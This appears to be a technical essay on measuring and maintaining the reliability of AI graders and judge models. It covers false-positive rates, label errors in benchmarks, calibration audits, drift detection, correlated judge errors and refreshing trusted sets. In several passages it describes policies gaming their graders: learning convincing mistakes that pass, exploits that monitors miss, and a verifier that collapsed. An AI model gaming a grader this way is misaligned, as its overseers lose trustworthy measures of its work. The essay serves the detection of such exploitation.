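If the grader rejects every wrong output in the set, the formula for the standard error gives zero, as if the true rate were certain to be zero. A better approach is to find the highest false-positive rate that would still give this result 5% of the time. A grader with rate F rejects n independent wrong outputs in a row with probability (1 − F)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − F) = −3.0, and for small F this means

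F ≈ 3/n.

By the *rule of three*, a grader that accepts none of 60 wrong outputs could still have a false-positive rate as high as about 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 300 wrong outputs, and the grader must accept none of them. If 2% of outputs are wrong, finding 300 means labeling about 15,000.

The approximation is poor for very small sets, but the exact calculation is easy. If a policy is right 98% of the time, a sample of 300 outputs will contain about six wrong ones. Even if a grader rejects all six, its false-positive rate could be as high as 39%.

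The rule also applies to ways of exploiting the grader that don't appear in the set. If none of 300 random outputs contains a particular exploit, the policy could still be using it in up to 1% of its outputs.

### Right answers that experts marked wrong

These calculations treat the experts' labels as correct. Suppose instead that experts mark a share h of right answers wrong but never mark a wrong answer right. Of the items they label "wrong", the share that is mislabeled is

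m = h(1 − e) / [h(1 − e) + e].

As the policy improves, the numerator stays close to h, but the genuine errors in the denominator disappear. The table shows this effect for 10,000 outputs when h is 2%. The last column is for a grader that actually accepts 10% of wrong outputs and 95% of right ones.

| Policy's accuracy | Wrong outputs | Right outputs marked wrong | Mislabeled share of "wrong" items | Measured false-positive rate |
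|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 100 | 2% | 12% |
| 90% | 1,000 | 180 | 15% | 23% |
| 98% | 200 | 196 | 49% | 52% |

A perfect grader would accept every correct answer mislabeled as wrong, so when 98% of answers are right, it would seem to accept half of all wrong answers. More labels would only narrow the interval around that wrong figure. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* describes the same effect in medicine. When the reference diagnoses contain errors, the gap between a test's true and measured specificity grows steeply as healthy people become rarer in the sample.

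Mislabeled items also make graders harder to tell apart. If two graders accept equal shares of right outputs, the measured gap between their false-positive rates is the true gap times 1 − m. At 98% accuracy, a 40-point gap shrinks to about 20. A grader that makes the same mistakes as the experts can even score higher than a perfect one. For this reason, *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* treats label errors that correlate with the test's errors separately from independent ones.

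Experts can also overlook errors and mark wrong answers right. This hardly changes the measured false-negative rate, because it adds only a few answers to thousands of right ones. But it makes the measured false-positive rate too low, because it removes well-hidden mistakes from the "wrong" group, and the grader is likely to miss many of the same mistakes.

### What re-audits of benchmarks found

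Audits of benchmark answer keys show that label errors can account for a large share of strong models' recorded failures. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) rechecked samples from 15 older benchmarks, inspecting every question that at least one of several leading models had got wrong. On 300 grade-school math problems from GSM8K, the models averaged 10.1 recorded errors, or about 97% accuracy. After the researchers corrected the answers and removed faulty questions, the average fell to 5.2. On SVAMP, an easier set of word problems, it fell from 18.8 to 4.3.

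On harder benchmarks, an even larger share of a model's apparent errors can come from faulty questions, reference answers or scoring. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to audit six physics benchmarks, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the main model. Of 308 apparent model errors, the physicists attributed 194 to faulty questions or reference answers, 95 to the scoring program and only 19 to the model. On UGPhysics, where the model had scored 83%, they attributed only one of 22 apparent errors to the model.

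Those proportions are higher than they would be in a trusted set of random outputs, because on four of the six benchmarks, including UGPhysics, the physicists looked only at questions on which the benchmark had rejected all of the model's attempts. Repeated failure is a sign of a faulty question. A faulty question also doesn't mean the model's answer was right, since some questions had no definite answer.

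Expert review at the start doesn't rule out such errors. Three software engineers reviewed each of the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified when OpenAI built the set. OpenAI later had engineers re-examine the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks, most often tests that rejected correct programs for not following details the task never mentioned.

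OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. An automated review with a final human check counted 27.4% of tasks as broken, while human reviewers counted 34.1%. Some tasks had tests so incomplete that they passed unfinished work.

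Developers who select hard items for a trusted set will collect label errors along with them. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs whose 50,000 validation images people have relabeled twice. By one of these relabelings, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. Among the images that all 66 classifiers in the main experiment got wrong, the figure is 61%. Guo relates the two figures by

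share mislabeled among the selected = (share mislabeled overall × share of mislabeled images selected) / share of all images selected.

The selection kept only 3.8% of the images but about a fifth of the mislabeled ones. Each time a stricter selection halved the number of images, the share of wrong labels rose by a factor of about 1.4. A human check can prevent this rise. ImageNet-A is also a set of images that a classifier had failed on, but people then picked out the clear ones. Its error rate, estimated from one annotator's blind labels, was 10%, no higher than ImageNet's.

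### Effects on the scores of graders

Label errors have distorted tests of graders in the same way. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra as a grader on HaluEval, a benchmark of answers labeled as either supported by a source or hallucinated. GPT-6 accepted 20% of the answers labeled hallucinated. A team member who could see neither the labels nor the verdicts then rechecked the disputed items among 240 answers. This reduced GPT-6's count of mistakes from 32 to 4, so most of the "hallucinated" answers it had accepted were probably mislabeled.

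Correcting labels can also reveal a difference that wrong labels had hidden. On 1,500 RewardBench pairs, JEV and GPT-6 had the same accuracy by the supplied labels, 92.5%. Rechecking the disputed items among 400 of those pairs put GPT-6 ahead by 3.0 points (95% interval 0.8 to 5.3). On JudgeBench, the labels were mostly correct, and GPT-6's lead rose only from 14.6 to 16.0 points.

Label errors can also lower the measured AUC. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) tests a verifier that decides whether a stored answer can serve a new request. On borderline cases in one dataset, about 40% of the requests labeled unacceptable were in fact acceptable, according to a single annotator. If the verifier scores these like any other acceptable request, it ranks them below the correctly labeled acceptable requests only half the time, so the measured AUC is 0.6 times the true AUC plus 0.2. The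 verifier's measured AUC of 0.71 would then correspond to a true AUC of about 0.85.

### Correcting or rechecking the labels

A developer who knows the experts' error rates can correct for them. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) does this for the share of outputs that people mark right, using the same kind of formula that Lee and colleagues use for graders. For the false-positive rate, the corresponding correction is

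true FPR = (measured FPR − m · TPR) / (1 − m),

where TPR is the grader's true-positive rate. In the last row of the table above, it turns the measured 52% back into 10%. But the result is very sensitive to h. If the developer believes that experts reject 1.5% of right answers when the true figure is 2%, the corrected rate comes out at 27%. Estimating h to within half a point would itself take about 3,000 right answers with labels more reliable than the experts' own.

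It is easier to have other experts recheck every item labeled "wrong". With a policy that is right 98% of the time, only about 40 of every 1,000 outputs get that label. Rechecking only the items on which the grader disagrees with the experts takes even less work, but it favors the grader because mistakes it shares with the experts stay in the set. Li and colleagues did this, apart from also rechecking 20 control items.

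Graders can help find suspect labels. Land and Bikel flag an item if stronger models are less likely than weaker ones to agree with its label. GPT-5.4 classified 81% of the flagged items as mislabeled or having no clear answer, compared with 3% of the others. Land and Bikel traced the errors to mechanical labeling rules, mistakes copied from older datasets and questions without a single best answer.

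However, the same pattern appears when the label is correct and every strong grader has marked a wrong output as right. A trusted set needs such outputs as policies improve, so someone should recheck flagged items before deleting them.

### Reweighting the old items

Since new labels are expensive, a developer may try to reuse old ones through *importance weighting*. If a type of output makes up a share p of the old items and a share q of the new outputs, each old item of that type gets the weight q/p. The error rate is then a weighted average in which each type counts in proportion to its share of the new outputs.

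Suppose a trusted set has 300 wrong outputs, of which 5% have a flawed plan but no other fault, and this type makes up 60% of the new policy's wrong outputs. Its 15 items each get a weight of 0.60/0.05, or 12. The other 285 get 0.40/0.95, or 0.42. The estimate now depends mostly on 15 items, and the *effective sample size* expresses the loss of precision:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw² = 300² / 2,211 ≈ 41.

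The reweighted set gives about as much precision as 41 new wrong outputs. For a false-positive rate near 10%, the margin of error grows from 3.4 percentage points to about 9. If only 100 of the 300 items were wrong outputs, with the same mix of types, they would be equivalent to about 14.

This formula is only a rough guide. *balance* (2023), a paper on software for correcting biased survey samples, notes that the formula assumes no correlation between the weights and the outcome. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) warns that ignoring the quantity being estimated can cause substantial error. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) argues that the derivation needs so many assumptions that the formula is hardly even a reasonable approximation.

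In the example, suppose the grader accepts 10% of outputs of the other types. If it accepts half of the flawed-plan outputs, the 300 items are about as informative as 37 new ones. If it accepts 1% of them, the items are about as informative as 152 new ones, because its verdicts on the heavily weighted flawed-plan outputs hardly vary. But the developer can't tell from only 15 flawed-plan items that the rate is so low. Even if the grader rejects all 15, the exact version of the rule of three allows a rate of up to 18%.

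The weights are also hard to obtain. A program can count how many new outputs are long or use a certain format, but estimating a false-positive rate requires knowing the mix of types among the *wrong* outputs. A better policy may have stopped making mistakes on one type of output but not another, and only labels on new outputs can show this.

Even correct weights work only if the grader's error rate within each type has stayed the same. In Fiedler's comparison, Gemma and Qwen answered the same questions, so weighting by subject could not have removed the differences in the grader's error rates.

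No weighting can account for a type of wrong output that the old set never contained, because its weight would be q divided by zero. The old items can only give a range for the grader's overall false-positive rate. If 30% of the new policy's wrong outputs are of an unseen type and the grader accepts 10% of the rest, that rate could be anywhere from 7% to 37%.

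## How to tell that a trusted set has gone stale

A developer who corrects a grader's scores with stale error rates will overrate the policy. If q is the share of the policy's outputs that the grader accepts, the correction can be written as

accuracy = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Suppose q is 90% and the true-positive rate is 95%. With the false-positive rate of 10% from the old trusted set, the formula estimates that 94% of the policy's outputs are correct. If the grader now accepts 50% of the policy's wrong outputs, the correct figure is 89%, so the developer reports a 6% failure rate when the actual rate is 11%.

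If the old set gives a false-positive rate of f₀ and the present rate is f₁, then

reported failure rate = true failure rate × (TPR − f₁) / (TPR − f₀).

In the example, the factor is 0.45/0.85, or 0.53, so the stale correction misses almost half of the policy's failures, however accurate the policy is.

Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee and colleagues proposed using it for judge models. It assumes that the grader's error rates stay the same on new data, even if the share of correct outputs changes. Lee and colleagues simulated calibration sets in which that share ranged from 25% to 75%, while keeping it at 50% in the test data. The corrected estimate stayed unbiased, but three other ways of using the same labels gave biased estimates.

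People who use the correction can't always check this assumption. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to 65,704 pairs of items from scientific reviews, using error rates from 164 labeled pairs. None of the labeled pairs came from two human reviewers, so the transfer of error rates to those comparisons is, in the paper's words, "a plausible but untested assumption".

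The correction also fails when the grader reports no failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with transaction agents in which the grader flagged nothing, although it recognized only about a fifth of known failure patterns. The reported failure rate of 0% could mean that the agents made no errors or that the grader missed every one, and only human labels could show which was true.

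### Labeling a sample of current outputs

The direct test is to draw a random sample of the current model's outputs, have experts label them without seeing the grader's verdicts, and compare the grader's error rates on this sample with those on the old set. The developer should compare false-positive and false-negative rates separately, because overall accuracy can hold steady while one of them rises sharply.

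Suppose the grader accepted 10 of 100 wrong outputs in the old set and accepts 10 of 20 in the new sample. The difference is 40 percentage points, with a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9/100 + 0.5 × 0.5/20), or about 12 points. The 95% interval runs from 17 to 63 points, which is enough evidence to call the set stale but not to estimate the new rate precisely. If the policy is right 90% of the time, finding 20 wrong outputs takes about 200 labels.

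A small sample that shows no difference is weak evidence that the old rates still hold. Fiedler recommends reporting the difference between two models in Youden's J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, with a confidence interval. The models shouldn't share error rates if the interval excludes zero, and sharing may still be unsafe if it doesn't. On math questions graded by Mistral Large, the difference in J between Gemma and Qwen was −0.12, with an interval from −0.25 to 0.02. The two models' accuracies were within half a point of each other, but the correction with shared error rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval from 3.0 to 15.6 points that excluded a tie.

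J can also stay the same while the error rates change. If the true-positive and false-positive rates both rise by five points, J doesn't change, but an estimate corrected with the old rates will be too high.

Running the grader on the old items again is a different test, because it detects changes in the grader. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, studied products that a judge model scores continuously. When the scores fall, either the product has become worse or the company behind the judge has changed the judge without notice. Li had the current judge keep re-scoring a fixed set of items with fixed human labels, so only a change in the judge could affect its scores on them. After a switch from one Gemini version to another, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs.

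Neither part of Li's monitor is designed to find a stale set. Nothing the policy does affects the old items, and the alarm for the product sounds only when the judge's scores fall. A policy that learns to make more convincing mistakes gets higher scores, so it doesn't set off the alarm.

Li also shows that repeating an ordinary significance test after every new observation leads to frequent false alarms, because each test has its own 5% chance of one. On streams in which nothing changed, a rolling test of this kind raised an alarm 75% of the time.

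In Li's alternative, the developer in effect starts with a stake of 1 and bets, with each re-scored item, that the judge has changed. If the judge hasn't changed, the stake doesn't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the developer looks. The same technique would suit a developer who labels a few on-policy outputs every week and wants to know as soon as the error rates change.

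### Causal Judge Evaluation

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) turn the direct test into a routine check for every new policy. They take a sample of outputs from a base policy, each with a cheap judge's score and a trusted label, and fit a curve that predicts the label from the score. They constrain the curve so that a higher score never predicts a lower label. A variant also accounts for response length, because judges often favor long responses regardless of quality.

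To evaluate another policy, the developer generates its responses to the same prompts, has the judge score them all, converts the scores with the curve and averages the results. The confidence interval must allow for error in the curve itself, so the method refits it on many resamples of the labeled data.

To audit the calibration curve, the developer next gets trusted labels for about 50 to 200 of the new policy's outputs and subtracts the curve's prediction from each label. If the average difference is close to zero, the old calibration is good enough for estimating that policy's average score. If not, the developer should recalibrate with the new labels or not report an absolute score.

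Landesberg and Narayan tested this on 4,961 prompts that people had typed to chatbots. The base policy was Llama 3.3 70B. The others were the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a policy built to give confusing, unhelpful answers. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge. The trusted labels came from GPT-5 rather than from people, so the test would not reveal mistakes that the two OpenAI models share.

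Without calibration, the 95% confidence intervals never contained the true average in 50 repetitions; with calibration, they contained it about 95% of the time. Calibration mattered less for ranking, where it raised the share of policy pairs in the right order from 91% to 94%.

Three of the four new policies passed the audit. The unhelpful one failed because the curve overestimated its quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The policy still ranked last, so the failure affected only its absolute score. In a separate experiment on programming problems, GPT-4o mini failed the audit when judging its own outputs, which it overrated by 0.065.

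These are fairly easy cases, because confusing answers are unlike anything in the base policy's sample and nobody had trained any of the policies against the judge. The larger Llama model is the closest to an improved policy, and the calibration held for that model.

The method failed when Landesberg and Narayan tried to save effort by reweighting the base policy's old outputs to stand in for the new policies' outputs. After they smoothed the weights, the effective sample size was above 80%, but the estimates ordered only 47% of policy pairs correctly, about the same as guessing. The base policy rarely wrote the kinds of responses typical of the new policies, and the probabilities behind the weights were unreliable. A high effective sample size therefore doesn't show that old items cover what a new policy does.

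The audit can also miss staleness because errors in opposite directions can cancel. Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge that it checks only the average and can miss errors in subgroups. If the grader only accepts or rejects, the audit can miss even a large change in the false-positive rate.

Suppose half the outputs in the calibration sample are right, and the grader accepts 95% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. An accepted output is then right 90% of the time and a rejected one 5% of the time, and the curve consists of these two numbers. Later, the policy improves to 70% right, but the false-positive rate rises to 32%. The better policy makes an accepted output more likely to be right, while the laxer grading makes it less likely. The two effects nearly cancel, so the average difference is about zero and the policy passes the audit even though the false-positive rate has tripled.

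This happens because the curve assumes that a given score always implies the same chance of being right, but that chance depends on how good the policy is. Lee and colleagues' error-rate correction assumes that right and wrong outputs each keep the same chance of being accepted. When Landesberg and Narayan compared the methods on 9,999 pairs of responses, their own gave confidence intervals about nine times narrower. But when they changed the share of positive labels in the calibration data from about 50% to 30%, their method's estimates were off by 0.14, while the error-rate correction stayed within 0.007 of the truth. A developer who has labels for on-policy outputs can check both assumptions.

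### Metrics that favor some translation systems

*A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* (von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak, 2024) directly measures how much the meaning of a grader's scores can change from one machine translation system to another. It studies XCOMET, the metric that agreed best with human ratings in the 2023 WMT competition. Using 15 Chinese-to-English systems, each with 1,177 passages that experts had rated, it estimates the average human rating that corresponds to each XCOMET score.

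The answer depended on the system. An XCOMET score of 0.7 corresponded to a human rating of −5.2 for Lan-BridgeMT, the best system according to the experts, and −10.2 for NLLB-Greedy, the worst. (The ratings count errors by severity, so zero is perfect.)

Von Däniken and colleagues fitted one curve to all the systems together and calculated how much the curve overrated or underrated each one. It underrated Lan-BridgeMT by 0.8 points and overrated NLLB-Greedy by 2.0. They call the 2.8-point gap between these extremes the metric's *system dependence*. The best and worst systems are only 4.5 points apart in human ratings, so this error removes more than half of the real difference. XCOMET ranked NLLB-Greedy 12th instead of 15th and put GPT-4 ahead of Lan-BridgeMT.

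Some of this error would occur with any noisy metric, since a single calibration curve pulls every system's score toward the overall average. The curve in *Causal Judge Evaluation* is affected by the same dependence on quality. A calibration built on a mixture of systems can correlate highly with human judgment and still be wrong for each system in it. This matters to a developer whatever the cause, because a trusted set with outputs from many models can be wrong about the current policy in the same way.

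### Warnings that need no new labels

Between audits, a developer can watch for signs that the policy's outputs have changed. These signs are easy to check, but they don't measure the grader's error rates.

A developer can check for staleness by training a classifier to distinguish outputs in the trusted set from the current policy's outputs. If the classifier does no better than chance on outputs held back from training, it can't detect any difference between the two groups. If it does better, something has changed, though it may be only length or formatting. Training is supposed to change the policy's outputs, so after a long run the classifier will nearly always succeed, whether or not the grader has become less reliable.

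*Failing Loudly* (2018), which compares methods for detecting such shifts, suggests a way to tell whether a shift is harmful. Experts label the examples that the classifier most confidently identifies as new, and the developer checks the model's accuracy on them. For a trusted set, this is a good way to find unfamiliar kinds of mistakes, but it doesn't give an overall error rate because the selected outputs are not a random sample.

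Distribution tests can also miss a real loss of performance. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), three kinds of test gave no reliable alarm while a classifier's precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. The inputs looked the same as before, and only their relation to the right answer had changed. The data were simulated tables rather than text, but a policy whose wrong outputs have become as polished as its right ones could produce the same result.

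*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) measured false alarms on streams of inputs to safety classifiers. It counted a detection as valid only if the alarm sounded after the shift began and did not sound on a matching stream without a shift. Detections were valid in 694 of 800 cases, with false-alarm rates between 2% and 10%. The alarm sounded on every shifted stream, so all 106 failures were false alarms.

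**A shift in the grader's scores.** These scores are already available, so tracking their average or spread requires no new data. A sudden jump in the pass rate is worth investigating, but the scores alone can't show whether the policy has improved or the grader has become easier to fool. In the example at the start of this section, the pass rate is 90% both when the policy is right 94% of the time and the grader's false-positive rate is 10%, and when the policy is right 89% of the time and the false-positive rate is 50%.

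Repeatedly checking whether a trusted set has gone stale also produces many false alarms. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) warns that ordinary tests for distribution shift have highly inflated false-alarm rates when run continuously, and that many of the shifts they find are harmless.

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) describes a detector meant to react only to harmful shifts. It uses a second model trained to predict the first one's errors. On four tabular datasets, the detector's two versions had false-alarm rates of 11% and 41%, and the second model's predictions explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in the true errors. A model that predicts a grader's mistakes would also have to learn from old labeled items, so it would have no examples of new kinds of mistakes.

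Graders judging the same outputs may disagree more when the outputs become harder to grade. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) uses disagreement between models to detect failures, and its method is designed to ignore harmless shifts in the data. The method depends on assumptions about how the data have changed.

Disagreement can also prove that graders have made mistakes, because when two graders give opposite verdicts on an output, one of them must be wrong. If they disagree on 60 of 500 outputs, they have made at least 60 mistakes between them, so they can't both be more than 94% accurate. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends this reasoning to verdicts with three options. On 25 pairs of chatbot answers, no possible answer key would have let both graders be more than 50% accurate on every kind of verdict.

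Such an alarm has no false positives as long as each item has a correct answer. But it can't identify which grader is at fault, or show that graders who agree are right.

The overall rate of disagreement can also stay flat while graders get worse. Suppose two graders each reject 5% of right outputs and accept 10% of wrong ones, their mistakes are independent, and half of the policy's outputs are right. They disagree on 13.8% of outputs. Later, 90% of the outputs are right and each grader accepts half of the wrong ones. They now disagree on 13.6%. They disagree on wrong outputs far more often than before, but fewer outputs are wrong.

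**A gap between the reward and an independent check.** During training, the developer can have a second grader score some of the policy's outputs, or run tests that don't affect the reward. If the reward keeps rising while the other measure stalls or falls, the policy may be exploiting the grader. Huang and colleagues compared their fine-tuned verifier's rewards with GPT-4o's scores and discovered that the verifier had collapsed.

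This check is the most useful of the four for finding exploitation because it compares two graders' judgments of the same on-policy outputs. It still misses exploits too rare to move the average much, and any mistake that both graders make. A gap can also appear without exploitation. The second grader may be too strict about a new but correct style of answer, or the policy may have improved on the training problems but not on the held-out ones. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that many reward models become less reliable when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning changes. The second grader therefore needs its own check.

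### Graders that make the same mistakes

Comparing graders works only if they make different mistakes. If two graders each accept half of the policy's wrong outputs and their mistakes are independent, they both accept the same 25% of those outputs, and comparing them won't reveal these errors. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.56, that share rises to 39%.

That figure comes from current models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* measured it for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs from RewardBench. Each judge was right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. A correlation of ρ among k judges makes their votes worth about

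k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. However many judges the developer adds, this number can't exceed 1/ρ.

| Judges | Mean correlation of errors | Equivalent number of independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models, two prompts each | 0.18 | 3.8 |
| Three Gemini models | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 0.19 | 3.8 |

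All four rows use the same 400 pairs. On a larger set of 1,133 pairs, the ten open-weight judges had a correlation of 0.21.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar pattern with nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct label was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had a mean correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. On 29 of those items they all chose the same wrong label, so a check for disagreement would have missed them.

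People also disagree about many of these sentences, so some of the "errors" are defensible readings. That can't be the whole explanation, because Kohli got nearly the same number of independent judges, 2.0, on pairs from RewardBench.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna et al., 2026) compared 42 LLM judges with human raters in eight languages. On subjective criteria, the judges agreed with one another as much as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% to 66% as high as people's agreement with one another. Most of this gap closed on the one criterion with a verifiable answer. Agreement among judges is therefore especially poor evidence of agreement with people when there is no answer key, which is also when developers most need a trusted set.

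A developer can make disagreement more informative by choosing graders that make different mistakes. Adding five open-weight judges to the six frontier ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the open-weight judges were right on only about two-thirds of the pairs, so many of their disagreements with the frontier judges would be false alarms caused by their own mistakes, and someone would have to investigate each one.

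The correlation between graders' errors also comes from labeled items, so it can go stale along with the error rates. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* simulated errors concentrated in a few judges and found that the measured correlation could fall even as majority votes became less reliable. If a policy learns to make mistakes that several graders accept, the old items won't reveal the mistakes or the overlap in the graders' errors. The graders' agreement will make the new outputs look correct until someone labels them.

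## Refreshing the set with outputs of the current model

Once a trusted set goes stale, the developer needs expert labels on new outputs to make it useful again. A *refresh* adds these labeled outputs to the set and removes old items that no longer contribute anything. It resembles the direct test for staleness, except that the new items stay in the set. The developer therefore has to decide which outputs to add, which to drop, and how to compare scores from before and after the refresh.

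### One refresh, step by step

The developer first saves a checkpoint of the policy and samples outputs from it, using the same prompts and sampling settings as in training or deployment. Outputs from another model can't replace these, even if the two models are about equally strong, because Fiedler found that a grader's error rates can differ widely between such models.

The developer next chooses which outputs experts will label. A random sample gives unbiased error rates but contains few wrong outputs if the model is good. Outputs on which two graders disagree usually include more mistakes, but labeling only those distorts the error rates.

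Suppose the policy writes 2,000 outputs and two graders disagree on 200 of them. Experts label all 200, plus a random tenth of the other 1,800.

| | Outputs | Labeled | Wrong, according to the experts | Wrong outputs that the grader in use accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graders disagree | 200 | 200 | 80 | 48 |
| Graders agree | 1,800 | 180 | 20 | 2 |

On the disputed outputs alone, the grader's false-positive rate is 60%. If every labeled output counts equally, the rate is 50%, because the grader accepts 50 of the 100 wrong ones. But each labeled output in the second row represents ten, so the 2,000 outputs include about 280 wrong ones (80 + 200), and the grader accepts about 68 of them (48 + 20). The false-positive rate is therefore 24%, with a standard error of about five points.

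*Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) uses the same kind of weight to preserve a benchmark's original mix when it scores models on only some of the items. Each of the k items selected from a category of n counts n/k times. The weighting works only if the developer samples from every category. If experts label only disputed outputs, the developer cannot use weights to estimate how often both graders accept a wrong output.

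Experts then label the outputs without seeing the grader's verdicts, because the verdicts could sway them toward agreement and make the grader look too accurate. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested judge models for this weakness by having them grade unchanged answers, in one condition with a failing score from an earlier judge attached, and concluded that such scores compromise the independence of the new judgment. Human experts may be harder to sway, but hiding the verdicts takes almost no effort.

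The developer uses the new labels to estimate the grader's error rates again. Pooling old and new items for this is a mistake. In the earlier example, the grader accepts 10 of 100 old wrong outputs and 10 of 20 new ones. The pooled rate is 17%, which is far below the 50% rate for the current model and above the 10% rate for the old one.

The right fix for a changed error rate depends on the cause. If the grader's scores have only shifted upward, a new threshold may be enough. If its scores no longer separate right outputs from wrong ones, the developer needs to give it better instructions, train it further, or use another grader.

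*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends testing a new judge model on a frozen set of items from the same domain before using it to score anything important. If the scores have all shifted by the same amount, the developer can recalibrate them. If the ranking of items has changed, the developer has to rescore the old outputs with the new judge. If the new judge no longer distinguishes between items, the developer should withhold its scores.

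The developer can then retire items that every serious candidate grader has judged correctly for several rounds. Experts need to recheck items that every grader gets wrong before the developer retires them, because the labels may be wrong.

Finally, the developer saves this version of the set and records the checkpoint, the prompts, each output's chance of selection, the labeling instructions and the exact version of the grader. The grader's version matters because companies change the models they host. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, an upgrade within one model family shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale.

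### Anchor items

Suppose the old grader scored 92% on the old set and a new grader scores 88% on the refreshed one. The new grader may be worse, or the new items may be harder. Exam boards have the same problem when they compare students who took different versions of a test. They solve it with *equating*, which relies on anchors, things the versions have in common. According to *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025), anchors are usually questions that appear in several versions or people who take several versions.

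Anchor items are old items that the developer keeps in the trusted set through the refresh. Suppose there are 200 of them, and the old grader gets 170 right and the new one 182. The graders differ on 20 items, and the new one is right on 16 of those. Two equally good graders would split at least that unevenly only about 1% of the time, so the new grader is probably better, and its lower overall score probably comes from harder items.

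Anchors can also put skill estimates from item response theory on one scale. When statisticians fit the two-parameter model to a set of graders, they usually define zero as those graders' average skill. If the graders in the next round are better, zero represents a higher level of skill, and the same items appear easier. Say the anchors have an average difficulty of −0.2 in the old fit and −0.9 in the new one. A grader with a skill of 0 on the new scale then has a skill of 0.7 on the old one. If the spread of the anchors' difficulties has changed too, the conversion is

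θ_old = A · θ_new + B,

where A is the standard deviation of the anchors' difficulties in the old fit divided by that in the new fit, and B is their old mean minus A times their new mean.

Linking through common examinees is easier with graders than with people, because a developer can run the old grader on all the new items, while few students could sit every version of an exam. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* links parts of a benchmark this way, since every model answers every item. But the old grader has to remain available. During the essay study, the researchers lost the use of an older model version when its provider restricted access.

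Rescoring the anchors can also reveal changes in the grader, as in Li's monitor. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts between judges. Anchors can reveal changes in the experts too. If experts relabel some anchors without seeing the old labels and reject proofs they once accepted, stricter labeling may explain part of any rise in the false-positive rate.

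The old items used as anchors should cover a range of difficulty. If a grader's training data includes some of them, those anchors become easier for that grader alone and the link breaks. Test makers look for questions whose difficulty has changed differently from the rest and drop them from the link. Since anchors contain an earlier policy's outputs, they can't show how the grader handles new kinds of mistakes.

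### Judges trained on newer answers

Developers can also use new outputs to retrain the grader. Singh and colleagues measured how much this helps on olympiad-style math problems from the DeepScaleR dataset. They divided nine open models into two groups by accuracy. The weak models, such as Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2-7B, were right 17% to 26% of the time. The strong models, such as Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B, were right 42% to 50% of the time and were mostly newer or larger.

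Each item given to a judge was a pair of answers from the same model, one right and one wrong. The team trained three base models as judges on about 70,000 pairs from either weak or strong models. No judge trained on answers from its own base model.

The three training recipes were supervised fine-tuning (SFT), direct preference optimization (DPO), and a combination of the two. SFT teaches the judge to imitate GPT-4o explanations that reached the right verdict. DPO teaches it to prefer such explanations to ones that reached the wrong verdict.

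The table shows results on about 2,500 pairs per test, all with questions the judges had not seen in training. A judge got credit only if it chose the right answer in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would score 25%.

| Judge and recipe | Trained on weak, tested on weak | Trained on weak, tested on strong | Trained on strong, tested on weak | Trained on strong, tested on strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
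| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 46.1 | 41.9 | 44.1 | 42.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | 39.4 | 33.9 | 39.6 | 40.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, both | 58.5 | 55.3 | 57.6 | 59.3 |
| Ministral-8B, SFT | 45.9 | 41.9 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Ministral-8B, DPO | 56.4 | 54.9 | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Ministral-8B, both | 56.7 | 53.3 | 58.8 | 60.9 |
| Mistral-24B, SFT | 47.5 | 46.6 | 45.9 | 47.7 |
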